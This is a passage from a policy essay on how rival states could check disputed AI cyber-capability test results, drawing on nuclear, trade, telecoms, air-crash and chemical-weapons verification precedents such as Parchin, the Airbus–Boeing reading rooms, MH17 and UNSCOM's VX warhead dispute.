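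Olli Heinonen, who had held a similar post at the Agency, replied that he knew of no other case in which a country suspected of trying to make nuclear weapons had collected its own samples. Both he and Varjoranta could be right, because the 40 states may not have been under suspicion. Several Republican members of the US Congress called the arrangement self-inspection. Amano (2015) had already rejected that description in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, but said he had a legal duty to keep the arrangement secret. Other governments therefore had to trust the Agency's account of the procedure, much as Iran had to trust what the Agency said about the documents.

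Accounts also differed on whether inspectors were present for the sampling, and Amano spoke only of "monitoring". *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* reports that Western diplomats had told Reuters that Agency experts would be at Parchin to oversee the sampling. Iran's envoy Reza Najafi denied this, and The Times of Israel's *Iran* quotes him as saying that Iran had not let any inspector in to take samples or supervise. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* supports an account between these two, in which inspectors directed the work without being there.

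The difference matters because an Arms Control Association analysis that defended the procedure assumed that inspectors had stood beside the Iranian technicians. It defended Iran's role partly on the ground that inspectors can carry nuclear traces on their clothes from earlier visits to other countries. It added that three or four laboratories analyse the samples and must agree on the result. SIPRI's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016), which called such sampling unusual but not technically compromising, also assumed that inspectors were present. Laboratories can check each other's measurements, but they cannot tell whether someone wiped the surface properly. If the inspectors watched only by video, they had to judge that from the footage.

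The results did not help Iran. It had said that the building stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no trace of explosives or their ingredients, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2016), a Washington think tank critical of the nuclear deal. They did contain two particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Heinonen (2016), in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities*, complained that the Agency had put this finding in a footnote. He also cited a report that US officials linked the particles to past weapons work.

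Two particles are weak evidence of weapons work but fairly good evidence that Iran did not control the outcome of the sampling. The samples cannot show what an independent team would have found. Changes made to the site before the sampling were probably a more serious problem. Satellites had recorded demolition, paving and other work there since early 2012, and Amano said in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that this work undermined effective verification. Inside the building, he saw signs of recent renovation and no equipment.

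### When the accuser holds the secrets

Managed access protects the inspected state's secrets from the inspectors. In an AI compliance dispute, the accusing state hides its own secrets from the accused state, which wants to inspect the evidence against it. Applying the nuclear and chemical rules here requires inference, but some of them seem to work just as well when the accuser holds the secrets.

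An agreement could include a closed list of the kinds of evidence the accusing state may withhold. The list might cover task texts and solutions, working attacks, hazardous biological information, and details of how the accusing state obtained the model. The rule for counting successes, the computing budget and the weights used to combine results fit none of these categories, so the accusing state would have to hand them over even if it had marked them classified.

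Powerful states may not accept a list that short. The United States opposed a broad exemption for other countries but kept a national security exclusion for itself, and a leading AI power would probably want the same. A fallback based on the chemical weapons rules could let the accusing state cite national security but require it to offer another way to check the result. Someone would then report how much that check showed.

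Whichever list the states agree on, they also need someone to fill the Agency's role. Under Article 7, the state says what is secret and the Agency says what it needs to see. If the accusing state made both decisions, it could find a permitted reason to withhold each important transcript and declare the rest sufficient.

The duty to offer another way of checking also transfers well to AI test evidence. Suppose the accusing state will not release a transcript because it contains a working attack. It could black out the attack code and leave the rest, which might still show that the model crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Or, as in restricted chemical analysis, it could let someone read the transcript but answer only agreed questions, such as whether the model found the solution online. If the state refuses every alternative, the agreement could treat the model's pass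 on that test as unproven. Without such a penalty, the duty to make "every reasonable effort" would be hard to enforce.

Random selection may be the most useful of the three, provided that the accused state does the selecting. In the invented case, the model passed 116 of 200 private tasks, and 17 false passes would bring its score below the 50% limit. Suppose that the accused state picks 20 of the 116 passes at random and someone it trusts reads those transcripts. If 17 of the passes are false, the chance that none of them is in the sample is the number of ways to pick 20 valid passes divided by the number of ways to pick any 20:

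C(99, 20) / C(116, 20) ≈ 0.03

The reader would therefore find at least one false pass about 97% of the time. If 15 or more of the 116 were false passes, a sample of 20 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. Finding none would be fairly strong evidence that there are at most 14, which would leave the score at 51% or higher.

A small sample is much worse at settling a close case. Three false passes would be enough to pull the bottom of the margin of error below the limit, and a sample of 20 transcripts would miss all three 56% of the time. The reader would need 62 transcripts, more than half of the total, for a 90% chance of catching at least one. An accusing state that wants to reveal few tasks therefore has a reason to accuse only when the score is well above the limit.

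It would be easy to give a state accused on AI test evidence the same right to explain itself before anyone draws a conclusion, but a state that is told only "58%" has nothing specific to explain.

The biggest difference is who controls the evidence. An inspected state controls its site, so it can negotiate access to each part and decide how much risk to take. If it refuses too much, others can hold the refusal against it, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea. In an AI dispute, the accused state controls none of the evidence against it, and the only thing it can offer to open to clear its name is its own model. The accusing state can refuse to open its files without breaching any obligation, unless the agreement requires disclosure.

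The accused state would also struggle to know whether the records it saw were genuine and complete. The IAEA could watch Parchin by satellite, approve the sampling spots and send the dust to laboratories, but an accused state that picks transcript number 83 receives whatever file the accusing state says is number 83. The accusing state could reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the selection. This is a digital fingerprint that fixes the files' contents without revealing them. It would prevent later substitutions, but it would not prove that the original files were genuine.

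Covering up sensitive items also works less well for AI evidence. A nuclear inspector can often leave a machine under a sheet because the evidence is in the dust around it, and the chemical weapons rules protect information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. A private AI test task is both the secret and the evidence. Inspectors may still be able to see a crash when the attack code is blacked out, but nobody can judge whether a task belongs to the forbidden class without learning roughly what it asks the model to do.

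Finally, an AI inspection may need to protect the secrets of both states. Repeating a test on a closed model requires bringing the model and the tasks together. If the accused state runs the model on its own computers, it can record the private tasks. If it sends the model to the accusing state, it may lose control of a valuable and possibly dangerous file. Article 7 offers little help with this problem, since the IAEA seldom needs to hide its methods from the state it inspects. It did, however, have to protect material that others had given it in the "alleged studies" dispute. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, only the accusing state's secrets need protection.

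## Could cleared experts from the accused state examine the evidence?

Blacking out the secret parts of a test task may leave too little to check. The accusing state could instead let cleared experts read everything and restrict what they may repeat. It would have to trust them with its secrets, the accused government would have to believe their report, and the experts would need enough freedom to say something useful. Few people could meet all three conditions. Someone who has lived in the accusing state for years may pass its vetting easily but have little credibility at home for the same reason.

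The most detailed working rules for such an arrangement come from a pair of trade disputes about aircraft.

### The reading rooms in the Airbus and Boeing disputes

The United States and the European Union accused each other of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus, and took their complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between governments. The Boeing case covered a state tax cut and research support from NASA and the US Defense Department (Angeleska, 2020). To argue about lost sales, the two sides needed aircraft prices, production costs and details of sales campaigns, all of which would have been valuable to the rival manufacturer.

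In July 2012 the panel hearing one stage of the Airbus case adopted procedures for "highly sensitive business information", published in the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States*, an addendum to the panel's report. Each side listed the people who would read the other's secrets, with at most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers. The advisers could not work for an aircraft maker, one of its suppliers or an airline, but they could be outside lawyers who represented Boeing or Airbus in the case. Either side could object to an adviser, for instance over a conflict of interest, and the panel then had ten working days to decide.

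The location of the reading rooms may be the most useful detail for an AI agreement. The United States kept its secrets in a locked room at its mission to the EU in Brussels, and the EU kept its own at its delegation in Washington. Readers could work near their own offices while the owner of the secrets controlled the room.

Between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, readers used a computer with no network connection. They could not bring in recording devices, and they signed a log of what they had read. They could take away handwritten notes and aggregate figures they had calculated on the computer. When the case ended, the hard drives had to be destroyed, but the readers' duty of secrecy had no end date.

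The rules also limited what the owner could call secret. Neither side could classify as secret a general legal conclusion drawn from the data, such as a finding that a company had undercut its rival's prices. If the sides disagreed about whether something was secret, the panel decided. The owner could then accept weaker protection or withdraw the material.

Other governments that had joined the case could each name five people to read ordinary confidential information in the main submissions, but nobody from those governments could see the most sensitive material.

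Both disputes reached final reports under secrecy rules of this kind. In the Boeing case, the WTO panel put the most sensitive material in a separate appendix. The WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019* prints the rest of the panel's report with the secrets blanked out, and WTO members adopted the report in April 2019. The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018), the appeal report in the Airbus case, also has redactions. There was still some mistrust. In May 2013 the EU complained that the United States had broken the secrecy rules and gained unauthorised access to EU secrets, and the panel had to rule on both complaints.

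A dispute between military rivals would be harder. Airbus could lose sales if its prices leaked, but a leaked attack tool could be used against the state that wrote it. Both sides in the aircraft cases had handed over secrets, so each had something to lose if the other retaliated for a leak, whereas an accused state might have handed over nothing. The United States and the EU were also close partners. Their procedures relied on professional codes and on each government's responsibility for its own people, and neither side did security vetting of the other's people. The panel knew that the EU might need to submit material classified as "EU Top Secret" or lower, but promised to protect it only "to the extent possible".

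### The steps in an AI dispute

An AI agreement could adapt the WTO's procedures for a case like the invented one, with its 116 passes on 200 private tasks.

The accused state would first nominate perhaps six specialists in testing models for cyber capabilities. None of them should work for the developer, since they would learn from the evidence how to prepare its next model for the test. The accusing state would then vet them, looking at their past jobs, finances and links to intelligence services. It would need the right to reject some of them, but if that right were unlimited, it could reject everyone the accused government trusts. The agreement could require it to accept at least two of the six.

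The experts would promise in writing not to reveal the tasks and not to help train or test the developer's models for several years. The accused government should also promise in writing not to question the experts beyond their agreed report or punish them for its contents. The government's promise probably matters more, because the accusing state can do little to enforce the experts' promise once they have gone home.

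The reading room could be in the accusing state's embassy in the accused state's capital, as in the aircraft cases. That would be convenient, but the expert's government could question them every evening. A room in a third country would make this harder. Wherever the room is, the WTO's rule on notes would be too loose. An expert could copy a short working attack by hand, so notes would have to stay in the room.

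The isolated computer would hold the tasks, the reference solutions, the grading software and the transcripts that the accused state had selected at random. The expert could rerun the grader on the saved output to check whether it counts a crashed server as a success. The expert would also need to send the evaluators written questions, such as whether the model had internet access during task 83 or why the testers discarded the first run. The evaluators would have a deadline for each answer, and the report would list any question they left unanswered.

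The expert would report home on a fixed form, which might offer five marks for each of 20 transcripts: valid pass, grading error, leaked solution, too much outside help, or task outside the agreement's class. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to fill in that form, so it would carry about 46 bits of information, roughly as much as a computer uses to store a six-letter word. That is too little to hold a working attack, so the accusing state would have no good reason to block the form. The agreement could also forbid that state to change any of the marks, much as the WTO's rules kept legal conclusions from becoming secret.

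Marks alone may not persuade a government that wants to know why a pass was false. The form could leave room for a one-sentence explanation, such as "the server crashed before the model reached the flaw". The accusing state would check the explanation for secrets before releasing it.

An expert's memory is harder to control than the form, so the accusing state should assume that any task the expert has read is no longer private, and stop using it. The state could retire 20 of its 200 tasks and still have a usable test, but letting the expert read all 116 passes would mean retiring more than half of them.

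### What 20 transcripts would show

If 17 of the 116 passes were false, the score would fall just below 50%. An expert who read 20 passes chosen at random would then have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false pass (1 − 99/116 × 98/115 × … × 80/97), assuming the expert could recognise it as false.

A single false pass would not prove that the verdict is wrong. If 17 of the 116 passes were false, an expert who checked 20 would find about three of them on average (20 × 17/116 ≈ 2.9). Finding one in 20 suggests a total closer to 6, which would leave 110 passes and a score of 55%.

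That estimate is very rough. Finding one false pass in the sample is consistent with a total of anywhere from one to 23 among all 116. If there were 24 or more, the chance of finding at most one would be below 5%. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 46.5% to 57.5%, above or below the limit.

A correct verdict would often fail a test that allowed no errors. The error rate in CAISI's old cyber logs implies about 10 false passes. With that many, the score would stay above the limit, but the expert would find at least one false pass 86% of the time.

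One false pass therefore justifies a wider check but not a reversal. The expert could read the other 96 passes and count the false ones exactly, but this would expose those tasks. If the fault is easy to search for, as a crashed server often is, the expert could see fewer tasks. The evaluators could search all the transcripts for the fault, and the expert could then read a second random sample to see whether they had missed any cases.

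The corrected score also depends on the type of error. A false pass is recounted as a failure, so the total stays at 200. But a task outside the agreement's class should not have been in the test, so it is removed from both the passes and the total. Removing 17 passes for that reason would leave 99 out of 183, or 54%. To bring the score below the limit, the accused state would need to show that 33 of the passed tasks were outside the class (83 out of 167, or 49.7%). It would need to show more if some of the failed tasks were also outside the class, so the expert would have to see the failed tasks as well to apply this correction fairly.

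### Would either government accept the expert?

Current US rules would exclude almost anyone whom an accused government nominated. Non-US citizens cannot hold a US security clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Defense Department's security agency, DCSA. They can get only a Limited Access Authorization, which covers a single project and goes no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret. A Defense Department checklist reposted by ATO Pathways restricts these authorisations to people with rare skills who do not represent a foreign government.

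The same checklist also requires that the information already be approved for release to the person's country of citizenship, so a foreign national may see only what their government may see. If the United States approved that release, it could give the evidence directly to the accused government and would not need a cleared expert.

Congress has also excluded whole nationalities from inspections. The U.S. Code section *IAEA inspections and visits* bars nationals of any country that the State Department designates as a sponsor of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out an inspection under the Additional Protocol. The bar applies even to people who pass a background check or work for the IAEA instead of their own government. US officials must accompany all other inspectors at all times, and under a neighbouring provision, nothing in the Act permits anyone to give the Agency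 classified information. The list of designated countries has long included Iran but not China, so the same rule in an AI agreement would not necessarily exclude a Chinese expert. But Congress could easily copy and extend the rule.

US law is more flexible when the accused is a person. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defendants in federal criminal cases and their representatives may gain access to classified information under the Classified Information Procedures Act. A judge can supervise that access and punish a lawyer who breaks the rules. An AI agreement would probably need a similar legal exemption, but no court would have the same power over an expert who had returned to a rival state.

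A Chinese expert would also be bound by Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Chinese agencies could therefore lawfully ask the expert to describe a task that he or she had promised the United States to keep secret. They might not make such a request, and the accused government could promise in the agreement that they wouldn't. But an American vetting officer would have to decide how far to trust that promise, and a Chinese officer would have similar doubts about an American expert.

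The accused state can pressure an expert without using any law, especially if the expert's family lives under its control. It might want the expert to reveal the tasks or to mark valid passes as false. The accusing state could also apply pressure, by offering the expert a job or threatening to prosecute them for an invented leak. These are inferences, since nobody has yet tried this arrangement with AI evidence.

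As a precaution, two experts could read the same transcripts separately and submit their forms before comparing them. That would expose careless marking and make it harder for one frightened person to change the result, although it would do little if the same government had instructed both. The evaluators also have the transcript, so they would know when a mark was dishonest, but they would have difficulty proving it to anyone outside the room.

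The two governments could also choose an expatriate together. A national of the accused state who has settled in a third country with close family is harder to pressure. However, the accused government may regard such a person as disloyal, and it could still pressure relatives who stayed behind. WTO rules on expert groups, which advise panels on technical questions, bar citizens of the disputing states unless those states jointly agree.

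The two states would probably do best to agree on experts before any accusation, when neither knows whether it will be accuser or accused. Each would then have some reason to pick people whose findings it would accept even if they went against it. Once a dispute has started, the accused state can gain by rejecting every candidate and complaining that nobody has seen the evidence.

### Vetted staff at Huawei's UK centre

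Britain has used vetted staff who worked for the company they were checking. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre looked for weaknesses in the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. It belonged to Huawei's UK subsidiary, according to a summary of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei paid the staff, but as a general rule all of them had to hold Developed Vetting, the most thorough British security clearance.

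In June 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether the centre could be independent of Huawei's headquarters. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) records that the committee recommended that the staff be employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. At least, the committee wanted stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing staff. The HCSEC Oversight Board later reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. In its fourth year, it said that an audit by Ernst & Young had found no major concerns about the centre's independence.

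The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on a software blog, was suspicious of the British government. It asked why the centre's staff needed such a high clearance to read code that was not very secret, and whether the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ could use for spying. The post offered no evidence for this, but an accused government might well raise the same suspicion about experts its rival had vetted.

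The board's findings became less favourable to Huawei over time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to give assurance that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, by 2020 the board could offer only limited assurance about long-term risks, although another audit had raised no major concern about the centre's independence.

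Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) called the report's findings a sign that the centre was working properly, rather than rejecting them. This is fairly good evidence that people can do honest technical work while one side pays them and the other vets them. But Huawei had reason to be agreeable, since it wanted to keep its British customers and the report had cleared it of the more serious suspicion that Beijing was behind the defects.

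The centre's staff also had an easier task than a cleared expert would. They examined Huawei's secrets and helped to inform the British government, which had vetted the staff itself. A cleared expert would be vetted by the accusing state, examine that state's secrets, and then have to convince their own government. Huawei's case does not show whether Beijing would have believed the staff if they had confirmed a British accusation against China.

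### Russia's representative in the MH17 inquiry

Air-accident investigators regularly work with representatives of states that may share the blame. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation entitles the airline's state and the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built to send an accredited representative each. According to guidance from AAIB (2025), the UK's air-accident investigator, these representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, receive copies of relevant documents, attend tests, and join discussions of the causes. They can also comment on the draft report and ask for their comments to be published with the final version. They may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the consent of the state conducting it.

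In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board led the safety investigation, and Russia took part through an accredited representative, Oleg Storchevoy, the deputy head of its civil aviation agency. The Board sent the accredited representatives its draft reports on 2 June 2015 and gave them sixty days to comment, according to Kyiv Post's *Dutch Safety Board waiting for comments on final draft report on MH17*.

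The Dutch Safety Board's *Appendix V Consultation Part A* prints comments on the draft report beside the Board's replies. Russia pointed out a mistake in the name of the warhead, and the Board corrected it. Russia also complained that the draft had too little detail on the bow-tie-shaped metal fragments that identified the warhead, and the Board added more. But the Board rejected a demand to match the grade of steel, because manufacturers use cheap steel from many batches and a comparison with an intact warhead would prove nothing. It also refused to discuss where Ukraine's missile launchers had been, which it considered a matter for the separate criminal investigation. The Board rejected requests from Ukraine too, including one to state that illegal armed groups had controlled the area from which the missile was fired.

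This access did not persuade Russia. The Board's final report, published on 13 October 2015, concluded that a Russian-made Buk missile had hit the aircraft. The next day Storchevoy accused the Board of gathering evidence for "a previously chosen version" (Hartog, 2015, *Russian Media, Officials Continue Assault on Dutch MH17 Report*).

Storchevoy also used what the Russian team had learned inside the investigation. In a letter to the Board, he cited slides from a meeting of the representatives and photographs of investigators weighing one of the bow-tie fragments (Storchevoy, 2016, *Important facts on the Boeing 777 MH17 crash in Ukraine*). He said the photographs showed a weight of 5.5 grams, not the 6.1 grams in the report. He added that Russia had detonated a warhead of the same type beside a test aircraft, and that the blast left bow-tie-shaped holes not found in the wreckage of MH17.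 The Board replied that none of Russia's extra evidence was "new or significant", according to Central Western Daily's *Malaysia Airlines flight MH17*.

Secrecy during the investigation made it hard for the Board to answer public complaints. In August 2015 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the investigators had not shown Russia the missile parts they had found. The Board's spokeswoman told TASS, a Russian state news agency, that it did not comment on the process. According to Storchevoy's later letter, the Board showed the representatives photographs of five missile parts at a meeting that same month. The letter does not give the day, so the meeting may have come after Lavrov's complaint. A cleared expert's duty of silence could cause the same problem, so an agreement should at least let both sides publish the log of what the expert was shown.

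Other evidence later strengthened the case against Russia. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Update in criminal investigation MH17 disaster* (2018) traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022 a committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, concluded that by far the most convincing scenario was that Russia's military had supplied the missile to pro-Russian militias. The committee also accused Russia of spreading disinformation supported by false evidence.

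MH17 is the closest of these precedents to a dispute between rivals, and it suggests that access does more to correct a report than to win the accused state's agreement. Russia's comments improved the text in small ways, and because the Board published them, other governments could compare the objections with the replies. But Russia had strong reasons to reject the conclusion whatever its representative saw. The AI case would be harder in one way, because the Board did not have to keep the wreckage secret and could publish its reasons in detail.

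The MH17 inquiry also had representatives from several other states, who could judge for themselves whether Russia's objections were fair. By contrast, a cleared expert and the accusing state's evaluators might be the only people who had read transcript 83, and if they disagreed about it, other governments would have only their two accounts. In March 2026 ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, approved changes to Annex 13 for investigations in which a state has a conflict of interest. From November 2028, such a state may hand the inquiry to another country or invite third-party states to observe it.

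## Could a multinational panel with full access settle the dispute?

On a neutral panel, experts from states outside the dispute could read all the evidence. Other governments would then no longer have to choose between a cleared expert's account of transcript 83 and the accusing state's account.

The United Nations convened a similar panel in 1998, when Iraq disputed a US laboratory's finding that its missile warheads had held VX, a nerve agent. Experts from seven countries, including China and Russia, reviewed the evidence and unanimously adopted a report. Iraq still rejected the finding, and the other governments kept arguing about what the report meant.

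### Iraq's meeting with the experts

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical weapons and kept economic sanctions in place until inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could certify that it had. Iraq left the nerve agent VX out of its first declarations. It did not admit until 1995 that it had tried to make VX on a large scale, and by June 1996 it had raised its declared output from 240 kg to 3.9 tonnes. It maintained that industrial production had failed and that it had filled only three bombs and one rocket warhead, to test storage.

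In December 1997 UNSCOM and Iraq agreed to take their technical disagreements to joint meetings. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) sets out the rules. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, would invite "qualified objective international experts" from countries with the necessary knowledge, and the rules gave Iraq no say in who they were. UNSCOM would prepare a dossier for the experts and give Iraq a copy.

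The meeting on VX took place in Baghdad on 2–6 February 1998. The team had 15 experts from nine countries, three of them UNSCOM staff. They had spent the previous week in Bahrain with everything UNSCOM knew about VX, including inspection reports, interviews, sampling results and information from friendly governments. Iraq's dossier contained only its own declarations and supporting documents. During the meeting, the experts decided together, case by case, what else to show Iraq, within limits Butler had set. An AI agreement could usefully copy that rule, because the people judging the evidence are well placed to see which parts the accused state needs in order to answer.

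Iraq sent 25 people, most of them from its main chemical weapons plant. General Amer al-Sa'adi, who led them, repeatedly answered technical questions himself when his scientists tried to reply. Iraq also failed to provide interpreters for Russian, French and Chinese.

After ten sessions the experts concluded that Iraq could certainly make VX and had probably made it in quantity. Their final report put the possible amount at 50 to 100 tonnes, though of uncertain quality. They had too little information to say whether Iraq had put VX into weapons, and they called the meeting premature.

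Al-Sa'adi had to reply to their initial conclusions without a copy of them. He said that Iraq had rushed the move to industrial production and that the VX had quickly degraded. UNSCOM's inspectors had roughly confirmed how much phosphorus pentasulphide, a raw material for VX, Iraq had destroyed, and he said the amounts ruled out a hidden stock of VX. UNSCOM printed his remarks with its report. He still praised the meetings and asked for another after further laboratory results arrived, because he expected those results to support Iraq.

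### Three laboratories and four sets of samples

Iraq said that it had blown up 45 of its special missile warheads without UN supervision and buried the remains. It said that 25 had contained biological agents and 20 a mixture of alcohols. In April 1998 UNSCOM took samples from 46 fragments and sent them to a US Army laboratory in Maryland. The laboratory reported that 11 of them carried chemicals left behind when VX breaks down. It also found a stabiliser, which mattered because Iraq said that it had never managed to keep VX from degrading.

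Butler announced the result in June and called it "utterly unambiguous", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UN Progress Threatened by Major New Allegation* (1998). Iraq accused the American scientists of fabricating it for political reasons. A year earlier, Iraq had accepted the same laboratory's finding of VX residues at a dump site, which supported Iraq's account of where it had disposed of the agent.

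An international team of experts travelled to Baghdad in July and judged the warhead results valid, but Iraq would not accept them. Iraq had also demanded tests in other countries. UNSCOM took new samples in June and July and sent them to the US laboratory and to laboratories in France and Switzerland. A British minister told Parliament that all three laboratories were accredited under the Chemical Weapons Convention (Hansard, 1998).

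| Laboratory | Sampled in | Samples | Traces of nerve agent | Traces of a decontaminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, first set | April | 46 | 11 samples, VX | None |
| US, second set | June–July | 43 | None | 5 samples |
| France | June–July | 40 | 1 sample, agent uncertain | Yes |
| Switzerland | June–July | 83 | None | Yes |

The Swiss total and the 11 positive samples come from Reuters dispatches that a member of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (1998) mailing list copied out at the time. Most of the rest comes from the experts' report, attached to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998).

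Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two American sets. Suppose that 11 of the 89 fragments carried traces and that the samplers had picked fragments at random. The chance that all 11 would end up in the first set is

C(46, 11) / C(89, 11) ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. The real odds were less extreme, because pieces of one warhead would tend to carry traces together, and Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* says that the tests implicated at least two warheads. The later samples also came from different parts of the dump. But they contained the decontaminant and some unidentified compounds, and the April samples contained neither. The experts found "no obvious explanation" for this.

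Some experts suggested privately that Iraq might have washed the fragments after the first sampling, but UNSCOM officials told Reuters that they had no proof. The French experts thought that Iraq might have used the decontaminant to destroy biological agents. Others replied that the fragments came from the burial site of the chemical warheads, and that Iraq had declared using different substances on its biological warheads.

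Nobody had a reliable history of the fragments. Iraq had recently admitted that in 1992 it planted pieces of ordinary warheads where it claimed to have destroyed the special ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008).

Tampering with the first samples after they left Iraq could also explain the results. The later tests could not rule it out because the laboratories had tested other fragments. UNMOVIC, the inspection body that replaced UNSCOM, later changed the procedure. Under the rules in UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), at least two outside laboratories would analyse samples independently, Iraq would receive a portion of each sample, and UNMOVIC would keep another for reference.

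The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) follows a similar principle. At least two of its designated laboratories must test any samples it sends away for analysis. A laboratory earns and keeps that status by passing tests in which it identifies chemicals in samples whose contents the organisers know. The OPCW also mixes control samples with the real ones. In April 2018, after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW replied that a BZ precursor had been in a control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury. Control samples can expose a careless laboratory, but a government that learns only part of the results can use them to mislead.

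An AI panel could apply both ideas. Several members could read the same transcripts separately, with a few added that contain a known false pass, to check that each reader can recognise one. They would have an advantage over the chemists, since every reader could have an identical copy of transcript 83. But they would need the original transcripts, because a fresh run on different tasks would not answer the accused state's complaint about the first run, just as fresh fragments did not answer Iraq's.

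### What the experts agreed in October

On 22 and 23 October 1998, 21 experts from China, France, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States met in New York with UNSCOM's own specialists. They included chemists from the three laboratories, who were helping to judge their own work. The American chemists said they had reviewed their procedures and confirmed that no cross-contamination or other mistake had occurred. The report mentions no outside inspection of their laboratory. The French chemists said they could not confirm some compounds they had earlier reported in two samples.

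The French and American experts disagreed about the single French positive. The compound detected could have come from VX or from another nerve agent, such as sarin. The French said it might also have come from a detergent, but the Americans knew of no commercial product that would leave it. The report included both views in brackets without resolving the disagreement.

The experts still adopted the report unanimously. They judged all the data from the three laboratories "conclusive and valid". They said that the VX residues conflicted with Iraq's claim that the warheads had never held chemical agents, and that the decontaminant did not support its claim that they had held only alcohols. They recommended that UNSCOM ask Iraq to explain the history of the fragments and then the residues.

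The report does not directly state that Iraq filled warheads with VX, and readers disagreed about whether it had said so. Arms Control Association's *Iraq Blocks UNSCOM Monitoring; Security Council Calls for Review* (1998) reported that the experts had found that Iraq did. France's foreign ministry pointed out that the experts had not said the analyses proved Iraq had made VX "militarily operative". The French reading is accurate, but it leaves out the main finding, which was the conflict with Iraq's declarations. The experts may have been able to agree only because they did not directly state that Iraq had filled warheads with VX.

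### How Iraq and the Security Council responded

Iraq kept citing the three later sets of samples. Al-Sa'adi said that apart from one "suspicious" American test, nobody had found VX, according to IPS's *Experts See Evidence of Chemical Weapon* (1998).

On 31 October Iraq stopped all dealings with UNSCOM. The day before, the Council had adopted a plan for reviewing Iraq's compliance that offered Iraq little, and the Arms Control Association thought this might have been the trigger. Iraq backed down on 14 November, and UNSCOM asked it again for records of VX production in 1990. UNSCOM complained in its *Letter dated 20 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) that Iraq had replied only that production had failed.

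Iraq then sent its own analysis of the fragments and made a new, more specific charge that someone had deliberately tampered with the samples taken to the United States. In *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, Kofi Annan (1998) forwarded a report in which Butler noted that three international teams had by then upheld the results. US and British air strikes began soon afterwards, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

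The Council members' positions mostly matched their policies on sanctions. In June a British minister had said that the Russian delegate had no doubt about the American tests. France, Russia and China already wanted to relax the sanctions when the October results arrived, and diplomats told Reuters that those states could now point out that only the Americans had reported a definite positive. Cockburn (1998) reports in *Nerve-gas lab denies hiding results of Iraqi missile tests* that UN sources accused France of withholding its result while Iraq's deputy prime minister visited New York, which France denied.

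Distrust of UNSCOM also made the experts' work less persuasive. Cockburn reported that its former chief inspector had admitted that much of its information came from Israeli intelligence. In June 1999 Annan told the BBC that there was "a measure of justification" in claims that the United States had used UNSCOM for spying. Independent experts could do little to reduce this distrust, because UNSCOM had collected the samples, chosen the laboratories and invited the experts.

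The dispute flared up again that summer over UNSCOM's abandoned laboratory in Baghdad, which still held seven small vials of VX. UNSCOM said it had used them to calibrate its instruments. At Iraq's insistence, the UN sent a team with no UNSCOM staff to close the laboratory. The team's four members came from South Africa, Russia, Poland and China, and diplomats from China, France and Russia attended as observers (OPCW, 1999).

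The team found that someone had opened three of the vials and removed material. The OPCW's director told the Council that the missing VX had probably been used for calibration but that this "cannot be established definitely", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Debate over Iraq Remains Stalled and Acrimonious* (1999). Russia, China and France wanted the vials analysed in case UNSCOM had used them to contaminate the warheads. Other members replied that the laboratory had held too little VX to do this, and that nobody could trace the source of VX found on a fragment, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Acquiesces to Destruction of Toxic Agents in Iraq*.

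The majority won, and the team destroyed the vials on 27 July. Reuters' *International disarmament team leave Baghdad* (1999) reports that Iraq immediately accused the UN of destroying the evidence that would have cleared it. The scientific case for keeping the vials was weak, but keeping a sealed portion would have taken little effort and denied Iraq that argument. An AI agreement should forbid the accusing state from deleting any model file, transcript or log until the dispute is over.

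Later investigations did not settle the warhead question. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, also found that Iraq had not adequately explained its VX production or its work on VX weapons, according to UNMOVIC.

### The sinking of the Cheonan

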